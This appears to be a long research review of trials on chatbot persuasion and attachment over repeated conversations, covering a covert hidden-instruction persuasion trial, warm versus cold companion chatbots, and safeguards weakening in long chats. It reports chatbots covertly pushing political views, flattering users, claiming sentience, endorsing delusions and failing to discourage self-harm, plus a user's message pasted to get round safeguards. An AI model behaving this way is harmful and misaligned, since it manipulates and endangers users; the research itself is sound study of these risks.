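This is an approximation, because it multiplies an average by a median and because some of the argument may have been in sentences that didn't name the policy. Still, the eight-week dose, counted in words, was probably less than a third of the dose in one open conversation.

The smaller dose doesn't account for the whole difference. If the effect were proportional to the number of words, 65 words would produce about 0.11 standard deviations, three times what the researchers found. They also estimated the effect on people who heard an argument only because of the hidden instruction. The instruction raised the share of people who heard one by 51 percentage points, so the calculation is approximately

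0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

This is still only a fifth of the open effect, and it assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never heard an argument. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief remark in a conversation about something else is a much weaker treatment than a sustained discussion. This explanation of the numbers seems right to me, since someone asking about a household budget has little reason to think about an aside on welfare policy, let alone reply to it.

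The effect was no larger in the third of participants predicted to give the chatbot the most openings for persuasion than in the third predicted to give it the fewest. The first group went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the second. The researchers made these predictions by replaying each participant's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction switched on.

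This looks like evidence that extra exposure adds nothing, but the trial was too small to show that. If every persuasive conversation added the same amount, each would be worth 0.034 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.028 standard deviations, and the expected difference between the two thirds would be

(1.87 − 0.78) × 0.028 ≈ 0.03 standard deviations.

The standard error of a comparison between two groups, each a third of the sample, is about 0.04, so random error would easily hide a difference of this size.

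Another comparison is weak evidence that the dose did matter. The chatbot argued for basic income more often and more directly than against it, and its arguments against often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. The covert effect was 0.057 standard deviations among opponents of the policy, who heard the arguments for it, and 0.022 among supporters, who heard the arguments against. Opponents weren't easier to persuade in general, because the open conversation moved them less than it moved supporters (0.22 versus 0.42). However, Velez and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results, and the two covert estimates may differ by chance.

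### When participants had to discuss the topic

A side experiment on the same platform shows that a hidden instruction can work much better. For nine days in July 2026, before the main trial, the chatbot either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with it, so the subject didn't have to come up by chance.

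The one-sided chatbot moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, about five times the effect of the eight-week covert treatment. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks, then to between 0.06 and 0.08 for several more weeks. After about nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant. Concealment alone evidently doesn't stop a chatbot from persuading people, but the comparison with the basic income experiment is loose because the topic was different and the researchers had not preregistered this experiment.

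### Immediate and delayed measurements

The side experiment also shows why the tenfold gap between 0.36 and 0.034 is hard to interpret. Participants rated basic income immediately after the open conversation, while most people in the covert group had last heard an argument days or weeks earlier, if they had heard one at all. Some of the gap is therefore due to the arguments' effect fading over time.

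The effect of a conversation can fade almost entirely within a week. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, had American Democrats talk with a chatbot playing a typical Republican, while a control group debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. The conversation made participants feel warmer towards Republicans by 0.46 standard deviations immediately afterwards, but by only 0.05 a week later, which was not distinguishable from zero.

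The table applies the retention found in three studies to the open effect of 0.36. The covert effect, for comparison, was 0.034.

| Study used as a guide | Delay | Share remaining | Open effect after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 58% | 0.21 |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | About 9 weeks | 16% | 0.06 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36% to 42% | 0.13 to 0.15 |
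| Lira Luttges and colleagues | 1 week | 11% | 0.04 |

The three-week figure is probably the best guide, because it comes from the same platform and many of the same people, and nearly half of those who encountered basic income first did so in the last three weeks. Using it, the open conversation would still have been about six times as effective as the covert chatbot. The true figure is unknown. Velez and colleagues cancelled another survey planned for four weeks later because the first covert effect was so small.

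The covert results may also show the effect fading. It was 0.099 standard deviations among the 24 percent of respondents who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. But respondents with recent openings used the platform differently from the rest. The chatbot also mentioned basic income in only about 11 percent of conversations with an opening, so many of these respondents had probably not heard the argument that day.

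### Do survey experiments overstate political persuasion?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracy. They start from the idea that a message must reach people before they can accept it. Survey experiments guarantee exposure by paying people to have the conversation. If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only one user in 50 ever has it, the average effect across all users is 0.2 points. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same two steps, exposure and acceptance, to compare the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaigning.

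Political conversations seem to be rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of 250,000 American conversations from the last week of September 2026. Even with congressional elections about five weeks away, only 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. On the trial's platform, 0.04 percent of conversations concerned abortion and 0.3 percent concerned immigration. People who raise politics are likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

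A company could make its chatbot raise politics more often, but users might notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which quickly attracted attention. Even the restrained chatbot in the trial made people feel more strongly (by 0.13 standard deviations) that it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they didn't send significantly fewer messages during the trial. Outside auditors could also look for political slants by sending the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers.

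The trial's conditions mostly favoured persuasion. The researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, paid people to use the platform and added features to create openings for persuasion. The models could also persuade. In a separate test, open conversations about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. If covert persuasion is difficult under these conditions, it should be harder on abortion or in a presidential election. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, the political communication researcher Felix Simon similarly argues that AI is unlikely to have a significant influence on election results soon, and he worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions.

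This is a strong argument against the idea that a company could swing an election by secretly adding a paragraph to its chatbot's instructions. The argument is weaker if the company uses other methods. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a company could train a model to be more persuasive or feed it biased sources, and that people may consult chatbots about politics more often in the future. An effect of 0.034 standard deviations could also matter in a close election.

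The argument applies much less to people who receive a lot of persuasion. Eight weeks is a long time, but 65 words is a small dose, so the trial can't show that repeated persuasion fails to accumulate. It tested whether a chatbot could deliver much persuasion without the user's cooperation. Lack of cooperation was not an obstacle in the crisis cases.

### Other trials with repeated contact

People given access to a chatbot for several weeks may not use it repeatedly. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Chinese parents two weeks of access to a chatbot about the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes almost all cervical cancer. They randomly assigned 180 school classes to the chatbot or the usual health promotion, and included 2,671 parents in the final analysis. In the chatbot group, 7.1 percent of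 parents had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8 percent in the control group. Parents' willingness to vaccinate and confidence in the vaccine did not improve relative to the control group.

The typical parent logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes. Parents received a link to the chatbot every four days, which may have worked as a reminder to book. Those who used it more than twice were about twice as likely to book or vaccinate as those who used it once or twice (9.2 versus 4.5 percent). But parents chose how often to use it, and those already planning to book had more reason to come back with questions.

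Some studies repeat the survey but not the conversation. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), 124 people went through three rounds of moral dilemmas but talked with a model only in the second. Each person had about 49 interactions with it over 20 dilemmas, all in one session, so the third round measured how long that session's effect lasted. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) repeated both the survey and the task. In each session, participants discussed a political issue with an AI that either tried to win or looked for common ground, or they completed a writing task without an AI.

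Most of the other multi-session trials did not measure persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues studied relationship advice, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* measured preferences for AI support, and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tracked people's satisfaction with their social lives.

None of these trials randomly assigned people to different numbers of openly persuasive conversations about the same subject. Researchers could do this on a platform like the one Velez and colleagues built. They could give some participants one openly persuasive conversation about basic income and others eight, then survey everyone a month after their last conversation. A control group would need the same number of conversations about something neutral.

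## What grows and what fades over weeks of companionship and advice

Repeated conversations might increase a chatbot's influence even if none of them contains an argument. Someone who has confided in a chatbot every evening for a month may take its opinions more seriously than a new user would, much as people listen to their friends. Three large trials, lasting five days, three weeks and four weeks, tracked how people's feelings about a chatbot changed, and their results conflict on whether the relationship deepens.

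### A month with a warm or cold chatbot

Kirk and colleagues ran the longest of the three, a four-week trial of weekday conversations. They recruited a sample of 2,028 British adults that matched the census by age, gender and race. Another 1,506 people joined their single-conversation trial, and about 87 percent of them answered its final survey a month later.

The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. The researchers set its warmth at one of five levels with a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. They derived it from thousands of pairs of replies, each with one friendly reply and one detached reply.

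A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can override it. In simulated conversations, the user asked the chatbot halfway through to change its manner, for instance to act more like a tool. Models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, compared with less than 0.25 for models with the added pattern.

The researchers also randomly assigned the topic (personal and emotional matters or British policy) and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

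### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep wanting to play long after it stops being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They measured wanting once a week, mainly through what they call separation distress, which is how far participants agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

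People tired of the warm versions. After the first conversation, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings of the warm versions then fell by 0.17 points per conversation, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was

11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4 points.

The warm versions also improved people's mood more at first, but this benefit shrank over the month. They were never rated as more helpful.

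Separation distress, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and faster with warmer versions. The rise came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so it may partly reflect the end of the study rather than growing attachment. Someone who was just as attached in the first week had little reason to be sad on Friday, since the chatbot would be back on Monday.

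Two other measures of attachment are less open to this objection because neither mentions the conversations ending. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether participants wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they had used its advice. People assigned to emotional topics scored 7.2 points higher than people assigned to policy after one week and 10.1 points higher after four. The difference in how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts grew from 4.2 to 9.3 points.

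At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing for the extra time, yet 44 percent chose to say goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. But participants' sense that the chatbot understood them and was connected to them fell by 1.70 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions.

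### The dependency profile

These averages could reflect different people, with some coming to like the chatbot less and others coming to want it more. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting. Both rose for 45.2 percent of people and both fell for 18.1 percent. Another 13.8 percent liked the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23.0 percent wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming.

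To express the risk, they borrowed a measure from epidemiology. The number needed to harm is how many people must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

1 ÷ (share affected among exposed people − share affected among unexposed people).

There was one additional case of the dependency pattern for every 23 people who had a warm chatbot rather than a cold one, and also for every 23 who discussed emotional topics rather than policy. Among people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics, there was one additional case for every 11 people, or about 9 in every 100, compared with people who had neither. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.70, this implies that the pattern appeared in roughly 27 percent of people who had both and 18 percent of those who had neither.

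"Harm" is a strong word for this outcome. The classification depends on the direction of the two trends, so it includes people whose liking fell only slightly and whose distress rose only slightly. The distress trend also includes the jump in the final week. Because that jump affected every group, it can't by itself explain why the pattern was more common with warm chatbots, but people may have minded losing a warm chatbot more than a cold one.

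The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after a month. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The comparison with the single-conversation trial suggests that this gap arose because discussing policy helped a little, while discussing emotions made no difference.

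### Stronger warmth and more conversations

Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked with the second-warmest version (λ = 0.5). The warmest version (λ = 1) put some people off, perhaps because it claimed human experiences it could not have had. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports a similar reaction to chatbots prompted to act as companions, which people found slightly less likeable and trusted less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about λ = 0.28, already fairly near the peak.

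Belief that AI is conscious kept rising with warmth instead of following this curve. Participants answered questions about whether AI assistants are really conscious, have feelings, know that they exist, and feel pleasure or pain. After a month, people who had talked with warm versions scored 4.93 points higher on these questions than people who had talked with cold ones. In the single-conversation trial, the difference was 0.88 points and not statistically significant. For intentions to seek AI companionship, the difference was 5.83 points after a month of conversations and a non-significant 1.29 points after a single conversation.

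Comparing the two trials can't establish that twenty conversations change these beliefs and one does not. Each trial randomly assigned who got a warm chatbot, so both differences are sound estimates. But people were not randomly assigned to the trials, and the timing also differed. The repeated-exposure group answered right after their last conversation, while the single-conversation group answered a month after theirs. One conversation might have shifted beliefs by several points that day, with most of the shift gone a month later. To separate the effect of repetition from fading, the researchers would also have to measure beliefs a month after the twentieth conversation.

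The model was also more sycophantic at warmer settings, meaning more likely to agree with or praise users regardless of merit. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 36.9 percent at a setting slightly colder than any in the trial to 88.6 percent at a setting slightly warmer than any in the trial. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore come from sycophancy.

### Five days of advice about relationships

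Akbulut and colleagues found more growth in less time. Their participants discussed a different aspect of their relationships each day, such as how they set boundaries or show affection. Each person was randomly assigned a chatbot that remembered nothing between sessions, one that received summaries of earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their life, personality and habits.

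Most ratings rose from day to day in all three groups, and most of the increases did not differ detectably between groups. The table shows the estimated increase per session for the chatbot without personal information.

| Outcome | Points per session | Effect size per session |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Perceived competence | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Perceived usefulness | 0.14 | 0.12 |
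| Depth and intimacy of the conversation | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Willingness to take its advice | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Appropriateness of its replies | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Over the four steps from the first session to the fifth, closeness rose by 4 × 0.15 = 0.60 points, from an average a little below 4. The effect size of 0.19 per session would make that 0.76 standard deviations, but Akbulut and colleagues divided by the variation left over after their model had accounted for stable differences between people. This makes the effects look larger than the standardised effects in most persuasion experiments. The standard error of the first group's average implies that participants differed from one another with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so in more usual terms the rise is

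0.60 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations.

Personalisation made almost no difference to closeness. Averaged over the five days, each personalised chatbot differed from the ordinary one by at most 0.08 on the scale used in the table. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory had little effect on how much people liked the chatbot, although participants clearly noticed it. In their study, warm chatbots with no memory seemed more personalised than cold ones.

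Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation. This is reasonable, but the evidence for the effect of exposure is weaker. The trial randomly assigned people to a personalised or non-personalised chatbot, but gave everyone five sessions. Without a group that had only one session, it can't rule out that people rated the chatbot more highly because they had become better at using it, or because some topics suited it better than others.

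Personalisation did change how people received advice and shared information:

- After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations on the table's scale.
- The number of personal details that people disclosed grew by about 0.25 per session with the chatbot that had memory, compared with 0.16 with the ordinary one.
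- People whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile ended the week more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people with the ordinary chatbot.

Memory can't explain the first of these differences, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. But its instruction to tailor replies may have made it seem presumptuous. The profile group's reluctance partly wore off. Based on the estimated trends, their shortfall would have shrunk from 0.39 points on the first day to about 0.39 − (4 × 0.05) = 0.19 on the fifth.

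### Satisfaction with other people

A chatbot could also gain influence if friends and relatives come to seem less worth consulting. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. They asked everyone with a chatbot to have 12 conversations in three weeks, each with 7 to 20 turns, or 84 to 240 turns in all. They chose topics where flattery is risky, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and the sycophantic chatbot took the participant's side.

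By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. They were also almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. This shift appeared early and then persisted, so it is not evidence that the effect grows with exposure.

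Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human company seems less satisfying in comparison with a sycophantic chatbot. People with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points, and a statistical analysis linked the smaller gap to lower satisfaction. That link is a correlation, because the study didn't randomly assign how understood people felt. The main result also compares two chatbots, so it doesn't establish that the sycophantic one left people less satisfied than they would have been without a chatbot.

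Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no such harm in a trial whose control group used no chatbot. They had 183 people either talk with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, but a trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, twice the difference in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships, and they had tended to want company more to begin with.

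*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that in the 28-day ChatGPT trial, preference for human support fell by 10.3 percent and preference for AI support rose by 11.6 percent among people assigned to daily personal conversations. This is some evidence that AI support may replace human support.

### Where the trials disagree

| Measure | Akbulut and colleagues, 5 days | Ibrahim and colleagues, 3 weeks | Kirk and colleagues, 4 weeks |
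|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling close or understood | Rises | Rises with sycophantic and neutral chatbots | Falls |
| Usefulness or helpfulness | Rises | Flat or slightly down | Flat overall, falls for emotional topics |
| Engagement | Not reported | Not reported | Falls for warm versions, rises for cold |
| Sadness when conversations end | Not reported | Not reported | Rises, mainly in the last week |
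| Willingness to act on advice | Rises | Flat or slightly down | Rises for emotional topics relative to policy (as part of reliance) |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend | Not reported | Not reported | Flat after the first week |

Timing may partly explain the conflicting results on feeling close or understood. Kirk and colleagues first asked about it on the first Friday, after five conversations, the same point at which the trial by Akbulut and colleagues ended. A feeling that grows for a week and then slowly fades would fit both results, but not the steady rise that Ibrahim and colleagues found over three weeks. Participants in that study all discussed personal dilemmas, used a different model, and had conversations of at least seven turns. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

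People may also carry a relationship over from one chatbot to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk with a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. A heavy user might therefore need only a few conversations to grow attached to a new chatbot. But the study had no comparison group of people without a companion, so it is hard to know how much of the convergence came from ratings settling at each person's usual level.

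### Does attachment make people easier to persuade?

A direct test would randomly assign people to conditions that produce more or less attachment, let that attachment develop for some weeks, and then have the chatbot argue for something. None of these trials reports all three steps, though the existing evidence covers some of them.

The advice trials' closest measure of persuasion was people's willingness to act on the advice, which didn't consistently increase as they felt closer to the chatbot or more understood by it. In the five-day trial, willingness rose along with closeness. In the three-week trial, people felt increasingly understood but did not become more willing to act on the chatbot's advice. They were more willing to follow the sycophantic chatbot than the neutral one throughout, which may only mean that people like advice to do what they already had in mind.

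Trust might matter too. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues found that the covert chatbot moved people who had trusted the platform beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations and others by 0.021. The difference was not significant (p = 0.38), which implies a 95 percent interval of about −0.05 to 0.13. The trial could therefore have missed an effect of trust several times larger than the chatbot's average effect. People who trust a new platform may also be more persuadable in general.

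Single-session experiments, which can vary a chatbot's manner at random, give little reason to think that friendliness persuades. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether an invented city should approve a risk budget that experts recommended for its flood barriers. A chatbot then argued against the experts, using the same arguments for everyone. Adding greetings, praise and emojis made it less persuasive unless it also explained its points in terms of the participant's job or hobbies, and even then it was no more persuasive than the plain version. People who trusted the chatbot more were persuaded more, but neither friendliness nor tailoring worked by raising trust.

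*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch when 360 people discussed a charity with chatbots of different personalities. Participants trusted the pessimistic chatbots less, yet tended to donate more after talking with them. Across all the chatbots, people who trusted theirs more also gave more. So a correlation between trust and persuasion is poor evidence that making a chatbot more likeable would make it more persuasive.

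These experiments tested a friendly manner, including emojis, in a first meeting, which is a poor substitute for the closeness that can develop over a month of confiding in a chatbot. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) comes closer to testing that, with a chatbot that coached people to be more physically active over a longer period. Participants trusted the empathetic version more, and it tended to do better on step counts and on intentions to follow its advice. But people who accept a fitness coach usually want to walk more already, so the chatbot was probably helping them do what they intended rather than changing their minds.

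Kirk and colleagues have already collected much of the data needed to test directly whether attachment makes people easier to persuade. Each week, their participants discussed moral dilemmas with the chatbot and talked about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. Those assigned to policy topics also heard the chatbot argue for a policy, and rated their support before and after. The researchers have left the results on influence for a separate paper. If attachment does make people easier to persuade, the warm versions should become more persuasive relative to the cold ones between the first week and the fourth, even as people find them less engaging.

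## How user and chatbot change each other over a long exchange

Unlike the pills in a drug trial, a chatbot's messages can change greatly over a long exchange, because the model generates each reply from the preceding text, some of which the user wrote. Counting messages therefore treats them as equal doses, even though later messages may be more or less persuasive than earlier ones.

### Why the thousandth reply differs from the first

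The numbers inside a language model stay fixed during a conversation, but the context changes. The context is the text that the software feeds into the model each time the user sends a message, normally the company's hidden instructions, the conversation so far and the new message. On the first turn, it contains little besides the instructions and one question. By the thousandth, it may consist mainly of the user's theory and the chatbot's praise for that theory, and a reply that fits this text is likely to contain more praise.

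A new conversation starts with an almost empty context, unless the chatbot has a memory. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) explains that memory software extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones when the same user returns, and inserts them into the new context. Users can also carry text between conversations by hand. One of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues analysed asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another. The chatbot later claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

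### Drift towards the user

Drift is a change in a chatbot's behaviour as a conversation, or its memory of the user, grows longer. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested for drift using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students each held one continuous conversation with GPT-4.1 Mini, asking 90 questions on average. The researchers then had five models give advice on personal dilemmas, with and without a student's conversation history in the context. They measured agreement by whether the advice suggested that the person had done anything wrong.

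A short profile distilled from the student's conversations had the largest effect on three of the models, increasing agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full conversations (25%) but not significantly so with the profile, and GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either. Llama also became 15% more agreeable when its context held invented conversations unrelated to the student, so some of the increase in agreement may come from having any long context. The experiment compared two weeks of history with none, so it doesn't show whether agreement would keep rising over a third week or a third month.

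A model's positions can drift too. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of models discussed moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had switched its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9 percent. When the other model tried to persuade it by supplying information, GPT-5 switched in 72.7 percent of cases. Stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, but the models' choices of action, such as which software tool to use for a task, kept shifting as the conversation went on.

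On a separate set of political questions, GPT-5 changed its position only 1.7 percent of the time after researching the subject, so its answers weren't simply random. But the debates were a severe test, because the other model deliberately argued for the opposite view. For the safety requests, the researchers also picked cases that one model accepted and another refused. Few users argue this persistently, and a model may change its answer less readily when the question has a clearer answer.

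*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a person and a chatbot each shifted position during a debate. The researchers recruited 266 Americans and assigned each person one of 50 topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Some participants debated for at least ten minutes and five messages with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue against the participant's view. The control group read a written statement of the opposing view. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again, and the researchers had the model rate its own agreement based on the conversation.

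On a five-point scale, the model's position moved by 1.19 points on average, and the positions of people who debated with it moved by 0.87. But the control group's positions moved by 0.75 points, because the measure counts changes in either direction, including random ones. After adjusting for topic, the debate accounted for about 0.12 points of the human change, which was not statistically significant. When the chatbot had information about the participant, its position moved by 1.48 points, but the effect on the participant was still not significant.

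The design exaggerates this contrast. The researchers assigned the model an opinion, usually close to the opposite end of the scale from the one the participant had chosen, so almost any change had to bring the model closer to the participant. Jiang and colleagues also didn't check how much the model's rating would vary if they asked it twice, so the study has no equivalent of the 0.75 points for the model.

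The gap between the person's and the model's positions roughly halved, from 3.5 points to 1.7. This was a drop of 44 percent of the rating scale, but participants perceived a drop of only about 29 percent. Changes of position became rarer as the debates went on, though the longest debates had only about 25 turns.

A chatbot's drift toward agreeing with the user has opposite effects in persuasion experiments and crisis cases. In an experiment, a chatbot assigned to argue against the user may argue less firmly by the tenth turn, which would be one more reason for persuasion to level off within a conversation. In a crisis case, the chatbot already supports the user's views, and drift removes whatever resistance it offered at the start.

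### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For example, a chatbot might urge a suicidal user to seek help at the beginning but fail to do so hundreds of messages later.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested whether this still happens by replaying real conversations to newer models. They took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 users, gave each model the text up to one of the user's messages, and had it write the next reply. GPT-5.1 then checked the replies for 16 behaviours, including endorsing a delusion and discouraging self-harm. In a separate test, the researchers added earlier messages from the same conversation to the context.

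With 350 extra earlier messages, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1 percent of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0 percent. Every 100 added messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and of expressing a bond with the user by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. They had no detectable effect on sycophancy or on helping the user do harm. The 100-message estimates account for how often the chatbot had already behaved the same way in the conversation, so copying its earlier replies can't be the whole explanation. But the 350-message comparison could only use long conversations, which may have been more extreme to begin with.

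The models also differed widely in how often their replies involved delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious. The table shows the rates with at most 20 messages of context.

| Source of the replies | Delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, answering again | 50.3% |
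| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

GPT-4o wrote at least 64 percent of the original replies in these excerpts, yet it did much better when it answered the same messages again. The researchers had chosen excerpts that contained harmful replies, so a second attempt would tend to look better even from an identical model. This makes GPT-4o's second attempt a fairer baseline than the original conversations, and GPT-5.4 clearly improves on it. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, however, so progress was not steady. These figures don't cover the models OpenAI has released since.

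The test puts a new model into a conversation that an older one has already steered off course, and never feeds the new model's own replies back into the context. It therefore measures how well a model recovers from a bad conversation. The score could be a poor guide to how often the model would drift in a long conversation of its own, such as one of 500 messages.

### Romantic messages and conversation length

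In their study of the 19 chat logs, Moore and colleagues also examined which messages came before a long stretch of further conversation. For each type of message, they fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message is of this type, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error.

Because the equation uses a logarithm, e^β₁ is a ratio. If β₁ is 0.69, the ratio is about 2, so about twice as many messages follow a message of this type as follow other messages at the same relative point in a conversation. The ratio was more than 2 for messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, and more than 1.5 for messages in which the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

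It would be easy to conclude that a declaration of love keeps people talking for twice as long. The equation can't show this, partly because of how it accounts for a message's position:

messages remaining = total length × (1 − fraction completed).

Halfway through, a 40-message conversation has 20 messages left and an 80-message conversation has 40. Comparing messages at the same fraction of the way through their conversations is therefore largely a comparison of total conversation lengths. Suppose romance never comes up before the hundredth message and has no influence on whether anyone continues. Every romantic message would come from a conversation of at least 100 messages, while other messages would also come from shorter ones, so the ratio would still be well above 1.

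Differences between users could also produce the result. Romantic messages make up about 22 percent of all chatbot messages in the logs, but only 9 percent when each user counts equally, so romance was concentrated among the heaviest users. The researchers accounted for repeated messages from the same person in the margin of error, but differences between people can still affect the estimate itself. They acknowledge that romance and claims of sentience could promote heavy use or result from it.

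The order of events is clearer over a few messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Some of this increase is expected, since romantic messages tend to occur close together. To find out whether romance prolongs conversations, researchers would have to randomly vary how a chatbot responds to affection and count the messages that follow.

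### The feedback loop

Many explanations of the crisis cases involve a feedback loop. A user mentions an idea and the chatbot affirms it. The user becomes more confident and states the idea more strongly, and that statement becomes part of the context for the chatbot's next reply.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence, shows how quickly agreement could add up:

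new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence.

The strength is how many times more likely the reply would be if the idea were true than if it were false. Suppose an honest adviser would agree with a true idea 60 percent of the time and with a false one 40 percent of the time. Agreement then has a strength of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. A user who gives the idea a 10 percent chance of being true starts with odds of 1 to 9. After five agreeable replies, the odds are

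(1 ÷ 9) × 1.5⁵ ≈ 0.84,

which is a probability of 0.84 ÷ 1.84, or about 46 percent. After ten, the odds are about 6.4 and the probability is 86.5 percent.

This calculation is correct only if the chatbot is as honest as the user thinks. If the chatbot would agree with anything, its agreement is equally likely whether the idea is true or false, so the agreement has a strength of 1 as evidence and should not change the user's belief. If half the replies agree automatically and half are honest, the probability of agreement is 0.8 for a true idea and 0.7 for a false one, which gives a strength of about 1.14.

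| Agreeable replies | User thinks every reply is honest | User knows half agree automatically | User knows all agree automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 17.8% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 29.7% | 10.0% |

Ten agreements in a row should also make the user suspicious. An honest adviser would agree that many times in a row in about 1 in 10,000 cases if the user's idea were false, and in about 60 in 10,000 if it were true. Either way, a chatbot that always agrees is a much better explanation for the run than an honest one.

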